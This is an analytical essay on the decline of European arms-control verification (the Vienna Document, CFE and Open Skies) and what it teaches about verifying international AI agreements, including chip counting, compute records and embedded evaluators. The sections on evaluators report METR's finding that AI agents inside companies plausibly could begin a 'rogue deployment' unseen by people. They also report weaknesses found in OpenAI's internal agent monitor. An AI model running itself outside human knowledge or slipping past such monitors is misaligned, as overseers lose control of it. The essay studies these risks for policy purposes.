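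Russia has not renounced the Vienna Document. Its delegation said that its actions would depend on what other states did. Earlier, in August 2022, Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, had said that the document was formally in force but had no prospect of being implemented. He said that without trust, verification "actually becomes a source of intelligence information".

Ukraine declared after the invasion that it would no longer meet its reporting obligations, according to Douglas. It had good reason not to tell Russia where its brigades were. But Rosa-Hernández, writing in March 2023, counts Ukraine among the countries then supplying data. Both accounts can be right if Ukraine was reporting only to governments it trusted.

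Several states openly stopped sending data through the OSCE network to Russia and to Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory. Belarus announced in mid-2022 that it would resume verification, but Rosa-Hernández points out that it could pass whatever it received to Moscow.

According to Douglas, a large majority of participating States still met their obligations reliably by the end of 2025. Some, mainly NATO members bordering Russia, took part but withheld sensitive information from certain governments. A few others replied only selectively or not at all. The OSCE's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) similarly describes the exchange of military information as continuing "at a high rate", though some states sent nothing and others did not send their data to everyone.

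Douglas reports that inspections, verification visits and joint training still take place every week at the regional level, with very little publicity. Even one visit a week would be about fifty a year, compared with 117 inspections and evaluation visits in 2012.

Military staff keep this work going. The advisers and inspectors Douglas interviewed agree on its value more readily than politicians do, and smaller states described the exchange as a fallback when the political bodies are deadlocked. But several governments have cut their verification units to save money or because they could no longer justify them politically. Officers who knew the system before 2022 are moving to other posts, and their successors have seen it only in an emergency. Germany still has a well-staffed verification centre and trains inspectors from other countries.

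The political bodies are in worse condition. During 2024 one state regularly blocked meetings of the Forum for Security Co-operation, even when the agenda contained only standing items. The annual report does not name the state, but Douglas writes of a Russian blockade in the OSCE. Many of the yearly meetings on military matters did not take place. Western governments share responsibility, since they refused to carry on "business as usual" with Russia after the invasion. In March 2023 Gavrilov complained that they would not agree on dates for the meeting at which states review how well they have carried out the Vienna Document. Without that meeting, governments lose their main regular occasion for questioning each other about compliance.

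#### Lugano, December 2026

The foreign ministers of the OSCE, a body of 57 states, met in Lugano, Switzerland, in December 2026. The meeting ended on 4 December with a call to maintain the organisation's "ability to act" (OSCE, 2026).

On the same day, Alexandre Fasel, a Swiss state secretary, delivered a joint statement for Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Norway. EconoTimes' *Switzerland, United Kingdom and Norway Ask OSCE Forum to Map Politico-Military Risks* (2026) reports that the three countries asked the Forum to map new military risks, develop voluntary measures to reduce them, and present proposals during 2027. They listed emerging technologies, airspace violations and hybrid attacks among the subjects to discuss. The three were well placed to ask because, in 2026, Switzerland chaired the OSCE, the United Kingdom chaired the Forum, and Norway chaired the working group in which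 senior officials discuss security risks.

Voluntary measures would be weaker than the Vienna Document and closer to the Helsinki arrangements of 1975. They may be the most these governments can expect while Russia can block anything binding. The statement is a request from three states to a Forum that has had trouble agreeing on its own agenda, and it would not reopen Russia to inspectors.

### How the treaties fared

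Both of the treaties that once complemented the Vienna Document are in a worse state:

| | CFE Treaty | Open Skies Treaty | Vienna Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Treaty | Treaty | Political commitment |
| First major break | Russia suspends it, December 2007 | The United States leaves, November 2020 | Russia ends visits, January 2022 |
| Response | NATO members stop applying it to Russia, 2011 | Russia leaves, December 2021 | Some states withhold data from Russia and Belarus |
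| Later steps | Russia withdraws, November 2023; NATO members suspend it; Belarus suspends it, May 2024 | Remaining parties keep it in force | Russia stops supplying data, 2023 |
| What still works | Almost nothing | A few flights | Data and visits among most states |

The CFE Treaty achieved far more than the other agreements. According to the European Leadership Network, it eliminated more than 70,000 heavy weapons in the 1990s. Russia suspended the treaty during the dispute over ratifying its 1999 revision and, according to Davis, cited American plans for bases in Bulgaria and Romania.

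Russia left the treaty gradually. It kept attending the treaty's consultative group until March 2015, when Belarus began representing it there. Russia began the legal procedure for withdrawal in May 2023, and its withdrawal took effect on 7 November. By then it had not admitted the treaty's inspectors for almost sixteen years, though it had remained a party.

The Open Skies Treaty allowed hundreds of observation flights after it came into force in 2002. It was especially useful to smaller countries without good satellites. The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave, accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the borders of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. It left six months later. The Biden administration decided in May 2021 not to return, and Russia left that December.

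The treaty still exists, but the European Leadership Network reports that flights are now limited to Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, partly for lack of certified aircraft. One expert it consulted doubted that the treaty would ever revive, because governments no longer have a technical need for it. That may be true of governments with access to satellite pictures, but the flights also bring officers from two countries together in one aircraft to look at the same ground, which satellites do not.

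### Whether legal status mattered

Legal status made little visible difference to whether states complied. Russia stopped admitting inspectors under the legally binding CFE Treaty fourteen years before it stopped admitting them under the politically binding Vienna Document. On that evidence alone, the political commitment was more durable.

The CFE Treaty required much more of Russia than the Vienna Document did, and von Arx described the Vienna Document in 2011 as the less intrusive of the two. A government that resents its agreements will probably abandon the more burdensome one first, whatever its legal form. Fourteen extra years of light inspections are therefore weak evidence that political commitments last longer than legal ones, though they count against the idea that states drop political commitments at the first quarrel.

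The treaties also gave injured governments little more recourse than the politically binding documents did. When Russia suspended the CFE Treaty, the other parties protested, and four years later they stopped giving Russia their own data. No government took Russia to court. In 2022 states responded to the end of Vienna Document visits and the invasion of Ukraine by withholding data too, and they needed no legal justification for it.

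The CFE Treaty was legally binding, but Russia still broke its limits during both wars in Chechnya. The treaty set special limits on heavy weapons in the North Caucasus, and Russia was exceeding them when the deadline for reductions passed in November 1995. In 1996 the other parties agreed to redraw the boundaries of the restricted area in Russia's favour. In 1999, during its second Chechen campaign, Russia exceeded the relaxed limits too, and told the other parties that it was doing so. This openness had some value, and the treaty may have encouraged it. But the parties dealt with the breach by negotiation, much as they would have if the commitment had been political.

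Disputed sovereignty caused trouble under both the legally binding Open Skies Treaty and the politically binding Vienna Document. Russia kept Open Skies flights away from the borders of Abkhazia and South Ossetia because it regarded both regions as foreign countries, a status the treaty's other parties did not accept. The same disagreement keeps Russian forces in those regions out of the data exchanged under the Vienna Document, and making the duty to report legally binding would not resolve it.

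Legal form had a clearer effect on how states left. A state withdrawing from a treaty must give notice, and its withdrawal takes effect on a known date, so other governments can prepare and know who is still bound. Russia, by contrast, cited a virus when it ended its Vienna Document visits and has never said that it has left, so other states have had to infer its position from its delegation's statements.

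This vagueness may be useful if relations improve. Russia could return to the Vienna Document by sending its data one December and answering the next request for an inspection. To return to the CFE Treaty, it would have to negotiate with governments that have themselves suspended the treaty, then complete new legal procedures in Moscow. Bringing a treaty into force can take much longer than leaving it. The Open Skies Treaty took almost ten years to enter into force, but the American president took the United States out in six months without a Senate vote.

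Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia still apply a legally binding arms control agreement that followed the Dayton peace settlement of 1995. It was modelled on the CFE Treaty, with limits on heavy weapons and inspections to verify them. The OSCE helped to run it until the end of 2014, when the four governments took over, and holdings have stayed below the limits. The agreement has outlasted the larger CFE Treaty. Although its parties had fought each other only a few years before it was made, none has since decided that it would be better off without the limits.

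### The charge that it failed to prevent war

Participating States have fought major wars in Georgia, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine while the Vienna Document was in force. Davis concludes that Europe's arms control agreements, in their weakened state, cannot prevent armed conflict. Johan Engvall, a researcher quoted by Shakirov, calls the Vienna Document "essentially a fair-weather" instrument, too weak for a severe crisis.

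Its defenders reply that it was not designed to stop a deliberate attack. Douglas writes that none of the OSCE's rules on confidence-building or arms control had that purpose. Fasel said at Lugano that the purpose of the existing instruments "has always been more modest". This argument predates 2022. SIPRI described the Stockholm measures as suitable for "fair weather" in 1988, when they were widely thought a success.

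The reply is right about deliberate attacks but leaves out that the Stockholm negotiators wanted to make a surprise attack harder to prepare. So it is fair to ask whether the rules at least made invasion preparations visible.

The Vienna Document's measures largely failed in 2014, because Russia could use a no-notice exercise to help conceal its movements. They did somewhat better in 2022. Davis thinks the document allowed governments to draw critical attention to the Russian build-up. By mid-February Russia had about 190,000 troops around Ukraine. They were visible without inspections, but it remained uncertain whether Russia would use them.

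Russia's suspension of inspections in January 2022 was a better warning of the invasion than its refusal in February to explain its military activity. Such refusals were routine by then, but Russia had never before closed the whole country to inspectors. It had kept admitting them through the crises of 2014 and 2021, and had let a Swiss team into two regions near Ukraine only eight months earlier. The pandemic made the suspension ambiguous, and no government could have concluded from it alone that an invasion was coming. The suspension was still evidence that Russia now had something to hide or no longer cared what its neighbours thought.

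The claim that the regime exists to prevent accidental wars is hard to test. No war between Russia and NATO has started through a misunderstanding, but nobody can say how many misunderstandings the notices and inspections cleared up. The Vienna Document has a procedure for explaining hazardous military incidents, the kind of accident its defenders have in mind. Discouragingly, no state had ever used it by March 2025, according to the European Leadership Network. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and for some hours it was unclear whether Russia had struck a NATO member. Governments settled the matter with radar data and telephone calls instead of the procedure.

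## AI commitments between states and what inspectors could check

As of early December 2026, no agreement between governments requires a state to announce AI development in advance or to admit another state's inspectors. Since 2023, governments have made commitments on AI that, like the Vienna Document, are political and needed no ratification. Most are statements of principle, and the most detailed reporting comes from companies.

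### Declarations and questionnaires

In November 2023 Britain invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park to discuss "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that such systems could cause catastrophic harm and called on the companies building them to be more open, but did not promise to share any information with each other.

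Later summits did more to add signatories than to strengthen the commitments. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. About sixty governments signed a statement in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, both were among the more than 80 governments that endorsed a declaration relying on voluntary initiatives.

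The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Under the declaration, states should test their military AI and keep documentation "auditable by their relevant defense personnel", so each state's own personnel do the auditing. A separate military AI conference in A Coruña, Spain, produced another non-binding text in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, and the United States and China did not.

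The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, came closest to regular reporting. It agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and in February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a framework for reporting on the code. Developers who volunteer fill in a questionnaire on how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. The framework resembles the yearly exchange of military data under the Vienna Document, but companies report instead of states, reporting is voluntary, and nobody visits the companies afterwards.

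The European Union's AI Act requires companies to give a regulator advance notice of some AI training. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the Commission has no duty to pass this on to the United States or China.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement included no way to check compliance.

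The two governments went a little further during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two sides' published wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) nevertheless write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

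US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for a US-China dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The dialogue is to cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Bessent also wants a channel through which either side could promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

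A warning of this kind comes after something has gone wrong, whereas the Stockholm rules require notice in advance. It also depends on a government admitting an embarrassing failure to its main rival. States may agree on a channel and then not use it, as has happened with the Vienna Document's procedure for hazardous incidents.

| Commitment | Who joined | Notice to other governments | Inspection |
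|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | None |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | More than 50 states, without China or Russia | None | None |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | None | None |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 governments, without the United States or Britain | None | None |
| G7 reporting framework, 2025 | Companies and other developers that volunteer | Public answers to a questionnaire | None |
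| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 governments | None | None |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Two governments | Warnings of incidents, on terms not yet public | None |

### Proposals for confidence-building and for a slower pace

Researchers proposed confidence-building measures for AI well before these agreements. *AI and International Stability* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, 2021) suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reported on a workshop that OpenAI held with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. The participants discussed hotlines, shared incident reports,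 published descriptions of models, labels for AI-generated content, joint exercises and shared test data.

Those early proposals share the purpose of the European measures, but neither centres on inspections that a host cannot refuse. Later proposals that do rely on inspection tend to take the form of a treaty. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, published a draft titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban any training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of all but the smallest groups of advanced chips. It is closer to the CFE Treaty than to the Stockholm Document because it limits what states may have.

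More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is a request for the means of verification, since governments can hardly agree on a pace that none of them can measure.

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI's rate of improvement had to slow so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed three steps. Companies would first admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace together, and the United States would seek co-ordination with China while keeping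 its controls on chip exports.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for American legislation. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also wants a wider power to pace the most advanced development, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. The limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

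Amodei's scheme covers inspection inside American companies in much more detail than inspection between states. An evaluator based at Anthropic could confirm that the company had waited 60 days, but a Chinese official would have to trust that evaluator, and neither essay's outline gives China a right to send its own.

### What an observer can see from outside

A large AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that computers adjust over weeks or months of training. Training runs on specialised chips, which companies install by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres. These are warehouse-like buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment, and they are hard to hide. Since November 2025, the research group Epoch AI has published estimates for many of the largest data centres, based on satellite pictures, building permits and company statements. It can estimate a site's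 power use from the cooling equipment on and around the buildings.

Thermal imaging can also reveal equipment that does not appear in permits, without anyone entering the site. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, released thermal pictures taken from an aircraft over the Memphis data centre of the AI company xAI. They showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for a permit for 15.

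A site's power use gives a rough upper limit on its computing. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, needs about 1.4 kilowatts once the servers and cooling are included, so a site that draws 100 megawatts could run about 70,000 of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks, or one of 10²⁵ in four days. But the same chips could be used to answer customers' questions for those six weeks, and satellite images would show much the same building and heat. Observation from outside is ready now and works well for finding large sites, but it reveals little about what they are used for and would miss computing spread across many small sites.

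### Counting and locating chips

Inspectors could count AI chips. This is easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and a few designers sell them. Sales records would show roughly how much computing power a country or company could have bought.

Smuggling makes counts of AI chips unreliable. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The difference between those figures is enough chips for several frontier-scale data centres. American export controls also give Beijing a reason to refuse to declare its chips, because an honest declaration would include those that Chinese companies were not supposed to have.

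In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that helps verify a chip's location, partly by measuring how long signals take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is farther away, since the network may be congested. The method could expose a chip that has left its declared country if the owner keeps the software running, but it does not show what the chip is calculating.

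### Training runs and records of computation

Most proposed thresholds concern the training run, the long calculation that produces a model. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations, which an inspector could in principle calculate from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Size is a convenient measure of how capable a model is likely to be, but a fixed threshold goes out of date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take an eighth as many two years later and fall well under a limit set at the original figure. Companies also improve finished models with further training and by giving them more time to work on each question, so development no longer consists of one large run.

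Inspectors would need records of computation to check what a training run consisted of. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes the basic method. During training, the chips occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model's weights, and the developer keeps a full transcript of the run. An inspector later repeats the calculations for some segments of the transcript and checks whether the results match the fingerprints.

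Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments of equal length and the developer has falsified ten. An inspector who repeats 50 at random has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. Repeating 300 raises the chance to 97 per cent but takes 30 per cent of the original run's computing. The inspector must also do this somewhere secure, because anyone who can repeat the training can steal the model. The transcript covers only the chips that the developer declared, so a secret run on undeclared chips would not appear in it.

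In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) described how these methods might work together in six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer caught only half of all violations and the layers failed independently, all six together would miss fewer than 2 per cent. A government that planned to cheat would try to defeat several at once. Baker and his colleagues cautioned that some of the technology did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested, and wrote only that states could "eventually" verify compliance. Their proposal is therefore a research programme, and governments that wanted checks in 2027 would have to begin with satellites and people.

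### Interviews and evaluators inside companies

Interviews need no new technology. An engineer can tell an inspector which projects have priority, whether the records leave anything out, and how much work the company has handed to its own models. But engineers can be mistaken, and loyalty or fear can keep them from being candid. Voluntary interviews would be worth little in a country where the state can punish a whole family for disclosure.

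Embedded evaluators combine interviews with access to internal documents and systems. The most active is METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley. METR's first Frontier Risk Report drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents in use inside companies plausibly had the ability and motive to begin a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without people knowing. Outsiders could not have tested this with satellite images. However, all four companies are American.

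In another exercise, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was there as a guest, so it has no right to return and check the repairs.

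Anthropic has formalised its arrangement, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish their conclusions. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the team has six members, with company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis.

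### METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026

Three weeks later METR published an assessment that tested this bargain. METR wanted to learn how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the process that could lead to recursive self-improvement. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

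METR could see a great deal, including measures of each stage of training, the computing used in each, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one, according to the list quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

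Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. "About twice" is therefore a judgment, and it rests in good part on evidence that METR could not publish.

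METR was more confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October. An inspector who had counted Anthropic's chips and measured its power use perfectly would have seen computing grow on roughly the old trend and might have concluded that nothing had changed.

Relying on interviews alone would have led to the opposite error. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher may prepare experiments in an hour instead of two days but still have to wait for chips to run them, or learn nothing from the results. In a review that May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey and found that the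 company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk.

The access was most useful for comparing what Anthropic told the public with what it believed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public wording was defensible, but a reader would have taken it to mean well below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

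#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions on risk. The redacted material included estimates of progress in training methods, key intermediate measurements, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. METR reported no clear bottleneck ahead, perhaps its most alarming finding, but readers cannot examine the analysis behind it.

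Under the terms METR had negotiated, it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether a finding depended on them, and share its highest-level conclusions. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, which is better than an edited report that looks complete, but they still have to trust METR "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

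Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. The explanation is credible, since a description of how to double the speed of AI research would be valuable to any competitor. The concern would be greater with an inspector from a rival state, who would take the same details home. But Anthropic benefits from the secrecy, and it decided what to redact without anyone outside the company being able to overrule it.

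There were other weaknesses. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. To its credit, it criticised the redactions anyway, but an inspector that depends on companies for access has a reason to soften its criticism.

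Mowshowitz thinks Congress should read the full report and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That would give the evidence to a government with legal power over the company. The Chinese government would still have only the redacted version, and the American government has no comparable report on any company in China.

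## Could an AI monitoring arrangement take this form

METR could look inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Under a Stockholm-style arrangement, a foreign government could send its own inspectors to a data centre at short notice, and the host government would have to let them in.

Some published proposals borrow from the European documents. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) recommends using them for military AI, such as software that steers an armoured vehicle. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, expects states to refuse inspection of the software itself. He therefore prefers milder measures, such as exchanging information on research budgets, explaining accidents quickly and demonstrating new AI-equipped weapons to foreign officers.

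The example in Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) comes closer to the Stockholm rules. It would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let monitors follow it. Both could go on developing AI with less fear of a sudden leap by the other. Daley offers this as "a deliberately demanding reference case" for studying verification. It includes a joint technical secretariat and national laws that bind the companies, neither of which the Stockholm Document had.

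### An illustrative document

The terms below are invented to test how far the European clauses could be applied to AI monitoring. In this example, the United States, China and eight other states with large data centres adopt them as politically binding.

| Subject | Vienna Document | Invented AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly forecast | Calendar of exercises by 15 November | List of training runs expected to exceed 10²⁷ operations, by 15 November |
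| Advance notice | 42 days | 42 days, with the site, dates, number of chips and expected operations |
| Short-notice visits | Three a year, up to 48 hours each | Three a year, up to 48 hours each, to any site believed to use more than 100 megawatts for computing |
| Sensitive points | Military installations and equipment, among others | Model weights, source code, training data and customers' data |
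| Duty to explain | Reply within 48 hours, then meetings | The same, for unusual computing activity |
| Updates | By consensus, normally effective the same day | The same |

The forecast and the notice would transfer fairly well to AI training runs. A run of 10²⁷ operations on 500,000 H100 chips takes about 58 days and draws some 700 megawatts. A company has to reserve that many chips and that much electricity well in advance, so it should be able to tell its government about the run six weeks ahead. The drafters could also leave out the Stockholm exemption for exercises begun without warning to the troops involved, since a company has no need to start a run without warning its own data centre staff.

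Governments would have more trouble defining a training run. A developer could train two models with 6 × 10²⁶ operations each and then use the output of one to improve the other, much as a general staff can split an exercise of 14,000 troops into two of 7,000. The clause would have to cover the total computing that contributes to a model, including further training after the main run. Governments would still argue about which computing contributed to which model.

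The visits would be good for checking hardware but less good for checking what it is used for. At 32 chips to a rack, 500,000 chips fill about 15,600 racks, which four inspectors could count in eleven hours if each spent ten seconds on a rack. The host could not remove many racks in the 36 hours before the team arrived. But its engineers could stop one job and start another within minutes, whereas a moving tank division is hard to disguise.

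The list of sensitive points needs a different design from the Stockholm one. European inspectors could look at a training area without entering its buildings, so states could tolerate letting them choose any area. In AI, the activity of interest happens inside the building, so inspectors would have to enter the halls but stay away from the screens.

The duty to explain is the easiest clause to start with, because inspectors don't have to enter any site. It would also suit the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the channel is best judged as a confidence-building measure, since it has no verification or enforcement and leaves the balance of AI power unchanged. A 48-hour deadline would oblige the other side to answer, which a channel alone does not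 do. However, "unusual" activity would be hard to define. The Vienna Document refers to troops outside their normal peacetime locations, and computing has no equivalent.

### An invented case: spring 2028

The document takes effect on 1 January 2028. State A and State B, both invented, are rivals. State A's forecast for the year lists one large training run, due in September. On 3 April a different site in State A, with 500,000 chips, goes to full power. State B's analysts notice the site's heat in satellite images and spend three weeks confirming what they saw.

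| Time | Event | Progress of a 10²⁷ run begun on 3 April |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April, 9 a.m. | The site goes to full power | 0% |
| 24 April, 9 a.m. | State B asks for an explanation | 36% |
| 26 April, 9 a.m. | State A replies that the site serves customers and trains several smaller models | 40% |
| 26 April, noon | State B requests a visit | 40% |
| 28 April, 6 a.m. | Four inspectors reach the site | 43% |
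| 30 April, 6 a.m. | The inspectors leave | 46% |
| 31 May | The run would be complete | 100% |

The inspectors count the racks and read the electricity records, which show a steady load near 700 megawatts since 3 April. Customers' demand usually rises and falls over the day, so the steady load suggests training, though an operator could also fill the quiet hours with other work. When the inspectors ask for the record of jobs, their escorts call it a sensitive point. State A says that the company is training three models, each with about 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is below the threshold, and the inspectors cannot disprove this.

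State B already knew from its satellites that the site was large and busy. The visit added a count of the chips, a month of electricity records and an official statement that a later product might contradict. State B has this information 31 days before the model could be finished, which is enough time to call a meeting of all ten states but perhaps not enough to get an answer from them. It has also used its only visit to State A for 2028, so if the September run worries it more, it will have to persuade another government to go.

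If State A was telling the truth, the visit would have been more useful, because without it State B might have assumed that State A had made a secret advance, and might have told its own companies to hurry. The Stockholm measures were likewise better at reassuring a government about a harmless exercise than at proving that a government was cheating.

### Companies that do not take orders

The most important difference from the European case is who controls the sites to be inspected. The Stockholm Document could start within 101 days only because each government already commanded the military sites and forces it had promised to open. A defence minister can order a garrison to admit inspectors, but most of the leading American AI developers are private companies, and the president has no general power to make them admit Chinese officials.

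American experience with chemical plants suggests how long the delay could be. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opens private plants to international inspectors, in April 1997. Congress took another eighteen months to pass the law for carrying out these inspections, which provides for search warrants when an owner refuses consent, and inspections of private plants began only in 2000. AI legislation has been slow even without provisions for foreign inspectors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported in July on the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

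A government could instead make visits a condition of something the company wants, such as an export licence for chips. American officials already visit foreign buyers of controlled technology to check how they use it. But a licence condition applies only to companies that need the licence, and a company that thought the agency had exceeded its powers could sue.

Contracts would be faster than a statute. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's safety controls work. This shows that companies will accept outsiders without a statute, at least when the president asks, but not that they would accept a rival government's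 officials. A company that has volunteered can also withdraw.

Letting the clauses take effect at different times would best answer this objection. A government can promise to send forecasts and answer questions without giving anyone a right of entry, and it may be able to make companies supply the information under existing law. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so requirements made this way can be imposed quickly but also removed quickly. Visits could begin at government computing centres and at companies that consent, while legislatures worked on the rest. Britain did something similar on a small scale when it began to apply the Stockholm Document before Parliament had passed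 the law on inspectors' immunities.

With that reply, the form keeps some of its speed but loses reciprocity. The Chinese government can probably pressure a company to admit inspectors more easily than the American government can. If China had to admit inspectors in the first year and the United States only in the third, China would have little reason to start.

### Software that can be copied and moved

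Inspectors in Europe could count tanks, and each tank could be in only one garrison at a time. A finished AI model is a file that its owner can copy to a hundred data centres in an afternoon, and no inspector could find every copy.

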